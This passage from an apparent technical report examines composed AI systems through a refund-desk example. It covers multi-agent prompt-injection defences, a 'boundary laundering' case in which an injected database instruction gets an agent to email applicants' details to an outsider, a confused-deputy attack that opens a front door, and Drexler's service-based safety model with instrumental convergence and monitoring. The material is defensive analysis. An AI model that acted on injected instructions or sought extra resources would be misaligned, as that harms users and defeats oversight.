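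Protecting each agent separately doesn't protect a system of several agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of some job applications. The database contained a hostile instruction, which the orchestrator and database agent correctly treated as data. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

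The researchers call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it crosses a boundary. They also prove, under fairly mild assumptions, that the weakness is general. If one agent can read untrusted text and pass on what it has read in a request to another agent, some ordinary user request will make it do so. The second agent's plan will then depend on the untrusted text, however well each agent protects itself.

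Multi-CaMeL splits every request one agent sends another into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's planning model sees only the instruction, and code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The system was tested with 949 attacks per model on a version of AgentDojo that spreads the tools among several agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
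|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Only about nine of 4,745 attacks succeeded against separate CaMeL agents, and all of them involved boundary laundering. With so few successes, the last column is weak evidence by itself, and the proof is a better reason to separate the two channels. The zero for GPT-5.5 without any defence also suggests that the attacks were too easy for the newest models to resist. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lost a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

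Muruaga restricts what the second component may do, whatever text it receives. Each component has a scope, which lists the resources and kinds of data it may use, the actions it may take, and the combinations of actions it may not take. When one component delegates to another, code outside both models computes a new scope for the second. The new scope allows only what the first component's scope and the second one's role both allow, and it forbids every combination that either forbids.

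When one component calls another, it can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but it cannot do the reverse. If the reply model sent the payment model a refund request, the payment model would have no permission to propose the refund, because the reply model has none to pass on. The first component in the chain must therefore hold every permission the job needs, which is a good reason to make the orchestrator ordinary code.

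The list $X$ deals with actions that are harmless separately. An agent may need to read confidential files and to send external email, but the two together could leak the files. To test the rules, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into AgentDojo runs, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The rules cut the success rate of data theft from between 75% and 100% to zero, of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%, and of unwanted changes, such as false calendar entries, from 90.5% to 12.1%. They also lowered the success rate on users' own tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

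### Mandatory access control

Access control is *mandatory* when a central policy determines what each component may do, and the components can't change the policy or grant one another exceptions. Ji and colleagues apply mandatory access control to agents in a system called SEAgent.

SEAgent depends on labels for tools and agents. Each tool has five labels, which describe what it acts on (local data, an outside service or a physical device), whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, whether its results are trustworthy, and whether those results are personal. Each agent is labeled either trusted or "unfiltered", meaning that nobody has verified it. A language model can propose the labels, and a person then corrects them.

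During a run, code builds a graph with an arrow for every request, tool call and result. Before each tool call, it checks the graph for paths that match a rule. The rule for confused deputies denies any call above low sensitivity if a path leads to it from an unfiltered agent, however many trusted agents lie between them.

In the researchers' example, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside supplier. The search agent can't operate the front door, but it asks the household's lock agent to open it, and the lock agent does so. With SEAgent in place, code finds the path from the unfiltered search agent through the lock agent to the door and refuses the call, so the lock agent doesn't have to recognise that the request is suspicious.

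On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.1% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against an earlier isolation system called IsolateGPT, and never against SEAgent. But these attacks came through tool results. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for confused deputies, so the only evidence for that part of the defence is the front-door example.

The effect on ordinary work is also less clear than the researchers suggest. In one test, SEAgent was about as accurate as the unprotected agent and raised only two false alarms, both after an agent had used Wikipedia, which was labeled "unfiltered". When a second version of the test included SEAgent's memory component, accuracy on tasks with two tools fell from 74% to 50%. The test with several agents left out the labels and policies, so it can't measure how often the rules would block legitimate cooperation.

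SEAgent allows a call when no rule matches it. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended refusing by default, and Muruaga's system follows them by refusing any action without clear authority. This blocks more legitimate work, but if someone forgets to write a rule, users complain about a blocked action instead of an attacker being able to steal from them.

### Permissions on the refund desk

One of SEAgent's rules blocks sensitive actions that follow from unverified outside data. This rule could block every refund at the refund desk, because the desk's job is to make payments in response to customers' messages, so the retailer needs a controlled exception to it.

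The refund desk could copy an option in FIDES, a system that resembles CaMeL. *The LLMbda Calculus* explains that this option can let a value pass a policy if the value comes from a small set, such as yes or no, because such a value can have only a limited influence. FIDES's developers left the option off in their own tests. The policy model's decision on the refund desk would qualify, since its three possible values carry at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.6$ bits of information.

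| Component | Can read | Can do | Worst result if an attacker controls its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator (code) | The whole case | Call the components and look up the logged-in customer's order | Not open to persuasion, but a bug could expose other orders |
| Intake model | The customer's message | Fill in a record of numbers and fixed choices | A false claim about the purchase |
| Policy model | The record, the order and the refund policy | Return one of three decisions | Approval of a refund the customer isn't owed |
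| Payment model | The approved request and the original payment | Propose an amount and a method | A refund that is too large, up to the original payment |
| Payment code | The proposal and earlier refunds | Pay within set limits | Not open to persuasion, but a limit may be wrong |
| Reply model | The decision and the result of the payment | Write a message to this customer | A false promise or an offensive letter |

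The table assumes that the "reason" field contains one of the ten listed reasons and none of the customer's own words. An offer to accept half the price would then have to be classed as "other" and go to a member of staff. Code should also supply the reply address and remove any link that the retailer didn't provide, because Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that links and images in a chatbot's answers can leak data.

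The payment code could refuse automatic refunds above $100 each or $2,000 a day in total. Whatever happened to the models, the desk could pay out no more than $2,000 a day without a person intervening.

Merging the policy and payment models, as the evidence on accuracy suggested, would weaken security only slightly. An attacker who controls the policy model can already obtain an undeserved refund, and in both designs the payment code limits a refund to at most the full original payment.

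It would also limit a single general model. The composed desk adds protection because the model that reads the customer's message can't search the orders or write letters. This matters most if the general model could look up other customers' records. If code already restricts it to the logged-in customer's order, four models have a fairly small advantage over one.

### Where permissions don't help

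Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In Muruaga's tests, each area of work needed between three and nine forbidden pairs of actions, which is manageable. But in another benchmark, removing one pair raised the success rate of data theft from zero to 39.9%. If the retailer introduces store credit, it needs new limits on credit as well as new prompts. Otherwise, the desk may cap refunds but issue unlimited credit.

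Broad tasks also need broad permissions. An assistant that manages someone's inbox has to read, send and delete email, and those permissions are enough to do serious damage. Restricting the tools more tightly can prevent an agent from doing most of its work. *The Same Zero* (2026) reports that a filter on the available tools stopped every attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but the agent completed only 25.0% of its tasks, compared with 86.6% without a defence. *AgentDyn* (2026) includes more open-ended tasks that change as the agent works. With every defence the researchers tested there, the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks than it did without one, although most of the defences had done reasonably well on AgentDojo.

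Asking a person to approve sensitive actions helps with some of these tasks. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, so the retailer should reserve approval for the few cases where the amount justifies it.

A permitted action can still be wrong. Muruaga's rules stopped all 544 data thefts in that second benchmark, yet 60.4% of the attacks that needed only one harmful action still succeeded, because the agent had permission to take it. Similarly, a customer can falsely report that a kettle arrived cracked. Her message contains no hidden instruction, every component stays within its permissions, and the desk pays her. Limiting the models' permissions further would not expose the false claim, but the retailer can ask for a photograph or check the courier's records.

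## Running and governing a system of many models

The refund desk will need changes after launch, such as when the retailer revises its return period or a provider withdraws a base model. The only employee who knows why the payment limit is $100 may also leave. A composed system requires the retailer to maintain several prompts and base models, rather than the one of each that a general model needs, and the retailer may have a harder time establishing who is responsible when something goes wrong.

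### An inventory of components

The retailer needs a record of every component. A spreadsheet would be enough for a desk this small, and the entry for the policy model might look like this.

| Record | Entry for the policy model | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named manager in the finance department | Approves changes and answers for wrong decisions |
| Version | Version 14, on an exact dated release of the base model | Links a change in results to a change in the component |
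| Prompt | The full text, with all earlier texts | Lets staff restore the last one that worked |
| Training data | 6,000 refund decisions up to March 2026 | Shows which examples a new policy has made misleading |
| Permissions | Reads the request, the order and the refund policy; has no tools | Lets security staff compare the record with what the code allows |
| Tests | The test cases and the latest results | Gives a baseline for the next version |
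| Cost | Calls, tokens and dollars per case | Shows which component to make cheaper |
| Retirement date | The day the provider withdraws the base model | Leaves time to test a replacement |
| Users of the output | Payment model, reply model, monthly purchasing report | Tells the owner whom to warn before a change |

The last row is the easiest to forget. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) warned about "undeclared consumers", programs that use a model's output without its owner's knowledge. Suppose the purchasing department copies the desk's refund reasons into a report on which kettles to stop selling. If the support department then narrows the meaning of "damaged" in the intake model's prompt, the report will show that quality has improved when it hasn't. The paper recommends access restrictions, because engineers under deadline pressure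 will use whatever signal is most convenient.

Retirement dates matter for inputs as well as for models. In an example from Sculley and colleagues, a company changes its product numbering scheme and gives the model both the old and the new numbers during the transition. The model continues to rely on the old numbers for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model's results get worse. Abandoned code can also be dangerous. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because old experimental code behaved unexpectedly.

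A list of components doesn't show clearly how the whole desk affects people outside it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a provider's basic compliance task is to make an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons, and that classifying its architecture matters less. For the refund desk, this inventory is short. The desk pays customers and writes to them, reads their orders and messages, connects to the payment service and the order database, and affects the customers and the staff who handle referrals. The inventory would be almost the same if one general model did all the work.

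### Combinations of versions

A component gets a new version whenever its prompt, base model or settings change. Old and new versions are often live together, for instance while the retailer tries a new prompt on a few cases. If component $i$ has $v_i$ live versions and any version can work with any other, the number of different systems that a customer might meet is

$$N = \prod_{i=1}^{n} v_i.$$

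Four components with two live versions each give $2^4 = 16$ combinations, and eight components with three versions each give $3^8 = 6{,}561$. As calculated earlier, about 300 complete cases without a mistake are enough to show that a system's error rate is below 1%. Testing every combination to this standard would take 4,800 cases for the smaller system and almost two million for the larger one.

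Most of these combinations don't need to exist. The orchestrator can assign each case to a named *release*, a fixed list with one version of every component, and use that list until the case ends. If the retailer has one current release and one candidate, customers can encounter only two combinations, however many components there are. If the candidate changes only one component, the cause of a bad result is also easier to find.

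The disadvantage is that the finance department now has to wait for the next release to install a new policy model. This gives up some of the independence that attracted people to separate components. The retailer could let departments release freely when a change can't affect any other component, but that is surprisingly hard to determine.

### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley and colleagues call the difficulty the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were describing models that predict from many numerical inputs. If the typical values of one input change, training may alter the weight the model gives to all the others. The principle also covers changes to settings, training data and almost anything else that can be adjusted. They argue from experience and report no experiment, so "everything" is best read as a warning about where to look for side effects.

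The principle implies that a better component can make a composed system worse. Suppose the desk uses the separate check suggested earlier, in which two models each decide whether one kettle or two arrived damaged, and a member of staff settles any disagreement. Each model is wrong in 10% of cases, and their mistakes are independent, so both are wrong in 1% of cases, and nobody notices because the models agree.

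The retailer now replaces the first model with one that is wrong only 6% of the time. But the new model shares a base model with the second, and half of its mistakes are ones the second model also makes.

| | Old first model | New first model |
|---|---|---|
| First model wrong | 10% | 6% |
| Second model wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Models disagree, so staff decide | 18% | 10% |
| Both wrong, and nobody notices | 1% | 3% |

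The new model is more accurate and gives the staff less to do, but the desk makes three times as many unnoticed mistakes. Sculley and colleagues describe this effect in *ensembles*, groups of models whose outputs a system combines. An ensemble often works well because its members make different mistakes, and an upgrade can make those mistakes more alike.

Teams also adjust components to compensate for faults in other components. Suppose the intake model often records light scratches as "damaged", so the finance department makes the policy model give less weight to damage reports. When the support department later fixes the intake model, the policy model still discounts these reports and starts refusing customers with cracked lids. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such adjustments a *correction cascade*. It can reach a deadlock in which improving any single component makes the whole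 system worse. They advise correcting the original model or accepting the extra work of a separate one. In this example, the support department should have corrected how the intake model records scratches before the finance department adjusted the policy model.

The settings of current systems are entangled in the same way. Gravara and colleagues tested a system that retrieves passages for each question, then uses a router to send the question to a small local model or a larger paid one. The router chooses the local model if its confidence that the question is easy reaches a set threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the system did best with five passages, but with a threshold of 30% it did best with 15. A developer who chose the number of passages before the threshold would probably have missed the best combination. Gravara and colleagues conclude that designers have to run the whole workflow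 to evaluate each configuration, and that even a modest workflow can have thousands of them.

A developer can freeze a component to protect the others from changes to it. This works for a while, but Sculley and colleagues point out that frozen versions become outdated and that maintaining several versions takes extra work. A retailer that rents its models can keep them frozen only until the provider withdraws them.

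### Tests before and during a release

Running every test on the whole system would be slow and expensive, so it makes sense to use three kinds of test for different faults.

Contract tests examine one component at a time. For the policy model, they check that it returns one of its three permitted decisions, handles "unknown" properly and decides a fixed set of cases correctly. They use so little compute that the retailer can run them after every prompt edit. The test cases should include records produced by the intake model as well as handwritten ones. When the intake model changes, the retailer should regenerate its records and retest the policy model with them.

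Testing neighbouring components in pairs takes fewer combinations than testing whole systems, though the saving is large only for big systems. A simple chain of $n$ components with $v$ versions each has $(n-1)v^2$ neighbouring pairs of versions. The smaller system above has 12 pairs and 16 complete combinations, while the larger one has 63 pairs and 6,561 complete combinations. Pair tests can miss a fault that appears only when three components run together.

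End-to-end tests run complete cases, from the customer's message to the payment and the letter. Only these tests would reveal the rise from 1% to 3% in the example above, provided a person has worked out the right answer to each case beforehand. If the retailer counted only how often the two models agreed, the new release would look like an improvement.

In a staged release, the new version handles a small share of real cases first. Suppose a larger retailer with 2,000 cases a day sends 5% of them to a candidate release. The old release is wrong in 2% of cases and the candidate, unknown to the retailer, in 4%. After $n$ cases, the candidate has made about $0.02n$ more mistakes than the old release would have, while the number of its mistakes varies by chance with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.04n}$. The difference stands out clearly when

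$$0.02n > 2\sqrt{0.04n},$$

which requires $n > 400$. At 100 cases a day, the retailer would need at least four days, and somebody would have to check every one of those cases. Waiting for complaints instead would take much longer.

Staged releases, unlike fixed test cases, are also exposed to what Sculley and colleagues call hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world. If a new reply model tells customers exactly why the desk refused them, some will write again with a more persuasive story, so the intake model will start to receive different messages. The old release receives these messages too, so comparing the two releases would miss part of the effect.

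### Following one case through the system

When a customer complains, staff need a trace of her case to find out which component did what. In monitoring software, a trace consists of *spans*, each of which records one operation, when it started and ended, and which operation called it. On the refund desk, a trace would have a span for the whole case, containing a span for each model call and one for the payment.

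OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises such records so that a company can combine tools from several suppliers. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines names for the fields that describe an AI agent's work, including the agent's name and version, the model the program requested, the model that responded, the tokens used, and the type of any error. Recording both models is useful because a general model name may refer to different releases over time.

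The conventions cover much of what a retailer needs to connect a case to its inventory, but they aren't finished. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on the website of the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

Software advertised as following the conventions often follows them only partly. In the conference talk *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog compared several tools. Some replaced the standard field names with their own. One used the right names but stored every value as text, so the receiving system had to convert token counts back into numbers. Mismatched names can make a dashboard show zeros without an error message, and one noncompliant component can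 break the trace for the whole case. The rankings are Groves's personal opinion and Datadog has a commercial interest in the subject, but his advice to inspect the raw records instead of trusting a claim of compatibility is still sensible.

A complete trace may still not explain a wrong result. In the earlier example of the two kettles, where the intake model misread the message and the desk refunded $80 instead of $40, every operation finished normally. The conventions require an error type only when an operation ends in an error, so the trace would record no error. To find the misreading, staff would have to compare the customer's message with the intake model's record. The conventions make storing messages and instructions optional. Privacy is a good reason to leave them out, but without them the trace shows little more than that a call took place.

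Gravara and colleagues list tracing a loss in quality to its source as an open research problem for compound systems. Components interact, their errors accumulate, and measurements of speed or cost don't show where accuracy fell. For a single case, the retailer can try a *replay*, in which staff correct the intake record by hand, rerun the same versions of the remaining components, and check whether the refund is now correct. They should repeat the replay several times because the models' answers vary. This often identifies a component whose correction would have prevented the mistake, although correcting a different one might also have prevented it.

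### Salesforce's production system

*Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (Prasad, 2026) describes in unusual detail the infrastructure that Salesforce, a large business software company, uses to run many models together for two products. Agentforce runs AI agents for tasks such as customer support, and ApexGuru reviews code. The system handled an average of about 722,000 model calls a day for more than 8,000 enterprise users, and processed 136 billion tokens in March 2026.

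A request to Agentforce goes first to a planning agent, which divides it into parts. Other components search documents, run code or query a database in parallel, and another agent combines the results. All model calls pass through a shared gateway, which finds a running copy of the right model or starts one. Each model has its own circuit breaker. If the database component fails, the planner receives a structured error and can try to answer from text instead.

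Each model also scales separately. When Agentforce requests rose to ten times their normal level, calls to the model that prepares text for searches rose tenfold, since every request needs it. Calls to the dialogue model rose six- or sevenfold, and calls to the database component only two- or threefold. A system that scaled everything equally would have paid for three to five times as much database capacity as it needed. This is good evidence that separate components can reduce wasted capacity.

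Calling several models added little delay. A typical request needed two to four calls, and when the models were already running, coordinating them added 45 to 80 milliseconds to a response that took five to eight seconds. Running the same calls one after another would have added 1.5 to 3 seconds. The refund desk would benefit less because each of its models depends on the previous one's result, so the calls can't run in parallel.

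Shutting down idle models to save money caused a bigger problem. After 15 idle minutes, the search model took about 30 seconds to start, the classifier 20 seconds and the dialogue model 150 seconds. Because the dialogue model depended on the search model, their delays added up, and a customer could wait about 180 seconds. Prasad says that such delays "compound multiplicatively", which is incorrect here. Starting the dependent models as soon as the first one received a request cut the wait to about 65 seconds. Other measures probably contributed, since the dialogue model would still need 150 seconds to start. A retailer that calls a provider's models over the internet mostly leaves this problem to the provider.

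The main results compare the new infrastructure with Salesforce's older one, in which the company paid for a fixed number of machines around the clock.

| Use | 95% of requests finished within: old | New | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentforce questions | 880 ms | 420 ms | 4.8 times |
| ApexGuru code review | 1,250 ms | 540 ms | 5.7 times |
| Agentforce tool calls | 940 ms | 400 ms | 6.1 times |

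The cost figures are hard to trust because a reduction of 4.8 to 6.1 times is a saving of about 79% to 84%, but the paper's text reports 30% to 40%. The ApexGuru times don't match either, since the text gives 13 to 15 seconds for the old system under light use. These figures may measure different things, but the paper doesn't reconcile them. It also notes that paying per token can cost more than renting dedicated machines when use is constantly high.

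More importantly, most of these savings come from turning off idle machines, which a company could also do with a single model. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a composed system is cheaper than a general model. Prasad does make one direct comparison, reporting that Agentforce resolved about 33% more support cases without human help than bots with a single language model. The paper doesn't describe the cases, the single-model bots or how success was judged. Prasad and co-author Utkarsh Arora work for Salesforce, which sells Agentforce, so this result needs independent confirmation.

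The operational lessons are more convincing, partly because some of them come from Salesforce's own mistakes. Salesforce monitored each model separately and missed failures of the whole system, since every model could meet its own time limit while the customer waited too long. If four models each respond on time in 95% of calls, and slow calls are independent, at least one is slow in $1 - 0.95^4 \approx 19\%$ of cases. Salesforce then measured the complete response time and divided it among the components. It also began recording which agent made each model call, because five kinds of agent could share one model and nobody could tell which of them was expensive.

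The company valued being able to test a new version of one component without changing the others. Prasad reports that this cut the usual time for improving a model from two or three weeks to two or three days. However, such tests show only how the new component performs alongside the current versions of the others.

### Models and systems in EU law

When a system is composed of several components, a regulator has to decide what counts as the product. The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between AI models and AI systems. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, and separately those that place general-purpose AI models on the market. If the retailer builds its desk on a rented language model, the model's developer is the provider of the model. The retailer is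 the provider of the system if it puts the desk into service under its own name.

Model providers and system providers have different duties. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Meeting these duties does not show that a particular system, such as a refund desk, treats customers properly. The duties for systems depend mainly on whether the system is "high-risk", which includes systems for recruitment, creditworthiness, education and law enforcement.

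Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider determines. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that a system can fall into the high-risk category for listed uses only if its intended purpose matches one of them, and that the provider has to assess this before the system goes on the market. Handling refunds for kettles isn't a listed use. But if the retailer started selling kettles on credit and used the same policy model, with a new prompt, to decide which customers could afford the payments, the desk would be assessing creditworthiness. It would then probably become high-risk, even though the base model hadn't changed.

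Intended purpose also matters for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices, where the law singles out "safety components". The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, explains that an AI system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Being inside a regulated product isn't enough. A model that stops lift doors from closing on a passenger would presumably qualify, while one that only shortens waiting times would not.

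These rules could give companies a reason to divide a high-risk system on paper. For example, a recruitment system might use one model to turn CVs into a table and another to score the applicants. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and the first model, considered alone, seems to qualify. The law firm Arthur Cox says the European Commission's draft guidelines require complex and agentic systems to be assessed as a whole, while Hogan Lovells, another law firm, says only that the Commission *may* assess several systems together. On either reading, the provider can't safely assume that the table-making model is exempt. Hogan Lovells adds that a provider who relies on the exemption must carry out and document its own assessment before the system reaches the market.

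The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Act Update* that the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence how regulators classify systems. One commentator quoted by the legal news service Out-Law considers the passage on modular architectures among the more practically relevant.

The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Legal 500 gives the following dates.

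| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The duty to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in listed areas, such as recruitment and credit |
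| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices |

The new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. So for now, the refund desk's main duty under these rules is to tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system.

High-risk systems that reach the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This rule is hard to apply to composed systems, which tend to change a little at a time. Replacing the base model in every component would look like a significant change, unlike correcting one word in a prompt. A company that replaces one component every month could easily make a significant change over time without ever deciding to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* raises a similar question about agents whose behaviour drifts as they run, and concludes that a high-risk agent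 can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace that drift. A dated list of releases and their test results would at least give the company some evidence of what had changed and when.

### Components from several suppliers

Suppose the retailer buys its intake model from one software company and its policy model from another, rents the underlying base models from a third, and writes only the payment code itself. If the system is high-risk, the company that provides the complete system still has the provider's duties, even though it may know little about how the components work.

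Article 25 of the Act makes a company the provider of another company's system if it takes over that system in certain respects. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) lists three such cases: selling the system under one's own brand, modifying it substantially, and repurposing it for a high-risk use. So if the retailer bought a complete refund desk and used it to judge creditworthiness, the retailer would take on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system, and the seller wouldn't automatically have those duties.

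The same article also imposes duties on any third party that supplies an AI system, tools, services or components for a high-risk system. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that Article 25(4) requires the supplier and the provider to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This exemption could leave a considerable gap for a company that builds its system largely from free software.

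CERRE, a research centre in Brussels, notes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles the Act defines. For a composed system, the most important agreements are probably about changes. The retailer needs advance notice when its supplier plans to change the intake model. It also needs to know how long the old version will remain available and whether the supplier will help investigate a wrong decision. It should ask which base model each supplier uses, since components from competing companies may share one. The European Commission announced in December 2025 that it would write guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025).

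Different regulators could also supervise two systems that do the same job for customers, depending on who supplies the underlying model. Mondaq's *The EU AI Act* explains that since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had exclusive responsibility for AI systems built on a general-purpose model by the same provider. That would include a refund agent that a model developer built on its own model and sold as a finished product. The retailer's desk is built on another company's model, so a national authority would ordinarily supervise it.

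### Approving the parts and approving the whole

It would be convenient if the retailer could approve each component once and treat any combination of approved components as approved. Under some conditions this reasoning is valid. If component $i$ makes a mistake in at most a share $\varepsilon_i$ of cases, and the whole desk can fail only when at least one component has made a mistake, then

$$P(\text{failure}) \le \sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i.$$

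A system of four components, each with an error rate of at most 1%, fails in at most 4% of cases. This bound holds even if the mistakes aren't independent, so it is more dependable than multiplying success rates. But the bound depends on two assumptions that often don't hold in composed systems.

One assumption is that each component performs as well inside the system as it did in its approval test. The policy model's 1% figure applies to the records in that test, and a new intake model can suddenly change the records it receives. The approval would have to state which inputs it covers, and someone would have to check that the real inputs still resemble them.

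A system can produce a wrong result even when each of its components works correctly. In the kettle example, the customer received both a refund and a replacement because no single contract covers the rule "refund or replace, but never both". Someone has to write that rule for the whole system and choose a component to enforce it.

Component approval works best for limits that one component can guarantee alone. For example, a reviewer can approve the daily payment limit of $2,000 by reading the payment code and confirming that nothing can bypass it. A reviewer can't approve the accuracy of refunds this way, because it depends on the intake model, the policy model and how each handles the other's output.

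To approve the whole desk, the retailer would therefore need several kinds of evidence about how its parts interact:

- end-to-end results for the exact release that customers will use
- results from runs in which someone deliberately puts a false record at a boundary, as Santos did with tax decisions
- a map of which components can influence each sensitive action, including through requests to other components
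- a list of shared dependencies, such as a base model, provider or database, with an estimate of how often components fail together
- rules that cover several systems at once, such as the one about refunds and replacements
- a plan for monitoring, because tests before release can't include customers' reactions to the desk

Collecting all of this evidence again after every small edit would be excessive, and the retailer can use the map of influences to see what it can safely reuse. If the retailer changes only the wording of the reply model's letters, the evidence about the daily payment limit remains valid, because nothing in a letter can reach the payment code. The evidence about the intake model's accuracy is slightly less reliable, because customers read the letters and may write differently next time.

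## Whether a system of narrow parts stays narrow

The refund desk, as the retailer built it, can only handle refunds. This is mostly because a plain program calls the components in a fixed order, and because the desk can affect the outside world only by paying a customer, up to a limit, and writing to her. Giving each model a narrow job wouldn't have been enough to keep the whole desk narrow.

Narrow parts can form a general system. A NAND gate, one of the basic parts of a computer chip, takes two bits and returns 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. That is all it does, yet engineers can build any digital circuit from enough NAND gates because they are free to choose how to connect them.

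The same freedom matters among models. If an orchestrator has $k$ components and can call them in any order, up to $L$ times in total, the number of different sequences it can follow is

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} k^l.$$

The refund desk's program uses only a few routes through its four models. An orchestrator that could make up to six calls to the same four models, in any order, would have 5,460 possible routes. With ten models, it would have more than a million. Most of these routes would be useless, but nobody could review them all.

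The best-known safety argument for systems of this kind is that a system made of bounded parts can be safer than a single general agent, even though the system as a whole will be general.

### Comprehensive AI Services

Much early writing about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) assumed that it would be a single agent with goals of its own. Such an agent could be dangerous even if its goal sounded harmless, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and no risk of being switched off. This tendency is known as *instrumental convergence*. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that developers could get the same abilities from a large collection of AI services. He named this model Comprehensive AI Services. The safety argument runs roughly as follows:

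1. A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources.
2. Enough services can together cover any task, including the task of developing new services.
3. No single service needs long-term goals for this to work.
4. People can therefore have general AI without building a general agent that pursues its own ends.

Drexler's main example of a bounded task is translation. A translation system receives a text, returns it in another language, and then stops. It may need to know a lot of chemistry to translate a chemistry book well, but it applies that knowledge only to the text. In a 2018 talk with the same title as the report, Drexler described such a system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another, and doubted that it was an agent. By his argument, a component can know almost everything and still be narrow if its task is narrow.

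For the second premise, Drexler imagines tasks as points in a space with many dimensions, such as the type of work, the subject and the acceptable delay. Each service covers a region of this space like a tile. Software could represent a request as a vector $q$ and each service as a vector $s$, then choose the service with the highest cosine similarity,

$$\cos(q,s) = \frac{q \cdot s}{\lVert q \rVert \, \lVert s \rVert}.$$

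Online shops already match customers with products in a similar way, and Drexler cites Alibaba's use of the technique for billions of items. If no service lies close enough to a request, a slower and more expensive service can train a new component to fill the gap between the tiles, and AI research services can handle any gaps that remain. Filling gaps this way makes the collection comprehensive, but it also leaves the collection with no fixed limit. Similarity measures whether a service suits a task, not whether anyone should carry the task out.

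The third premise depends on how long tasks last. Suppose gaining extra computing power costs $c$ hours of work and then saves $r$ hours of work for every hour that the task continues. With $T$ hours left, the effort pays only if

$$rT > c.$$

If acquiring extra resources takes ten hours and then saves half an hour for every hour of work remaining, it saves time overall only when more than 20 hours of work remain. A two-year project to build a factory meets that condition, but a five-second translation does not. Critics have similarly objected that a rational service would seize extra resources whenever they helped with its bounded goal. Defenders reply that the time limit should leave no opportunity to seize resources and use them productively. This reply is convincing for short tasks but much less so for long ones. Drexler adds that developers can penalise resource use during training,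 which favours systems that use less.

Drexler doesn't claim that the model solves AI safety. He warns that services could empower bad actors and make dangerous agents easier to build, and calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in the collection of services. He also suggests that AI security services could contain dangerous agents that appear later. Critics argue that these services may arrive too late, because a service that designs weapons might need only narrow technical skill, while one that protects people from manipulation or bad decisions might need broad reasoning.

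### The open agency model

In 2023, after large language models had become widespread, Drexler proposed a more specific arrangement called the open agency model. It divides a large project among several roles, as an organisation does.

| | Single agent | Open agency |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Part of the agent | People supply them as prompts |
| Plans | Inside the agent and possibly secret | Several models write competing plans, and other models criticise them |
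| Actions | The same agent carries out the plan | Separate agents do limited tasks with budgets and schedules |
| Control | People confront an agent that may deceive them | Independent monitors report problems, and people revise the plans |

Suppose the retailer wants to build a warehouse. Several models would propose designs, others would look for flaws, and the managers would choose a design. Different agents would then order materials or schedule deliveries, each with its own spending limit. Drexler thinks a single agent is fine for narrow tasks such as driving a car, but he objects to combining planning, decisions, action and auditing in one opaque process when a project needs many skills over a long time.

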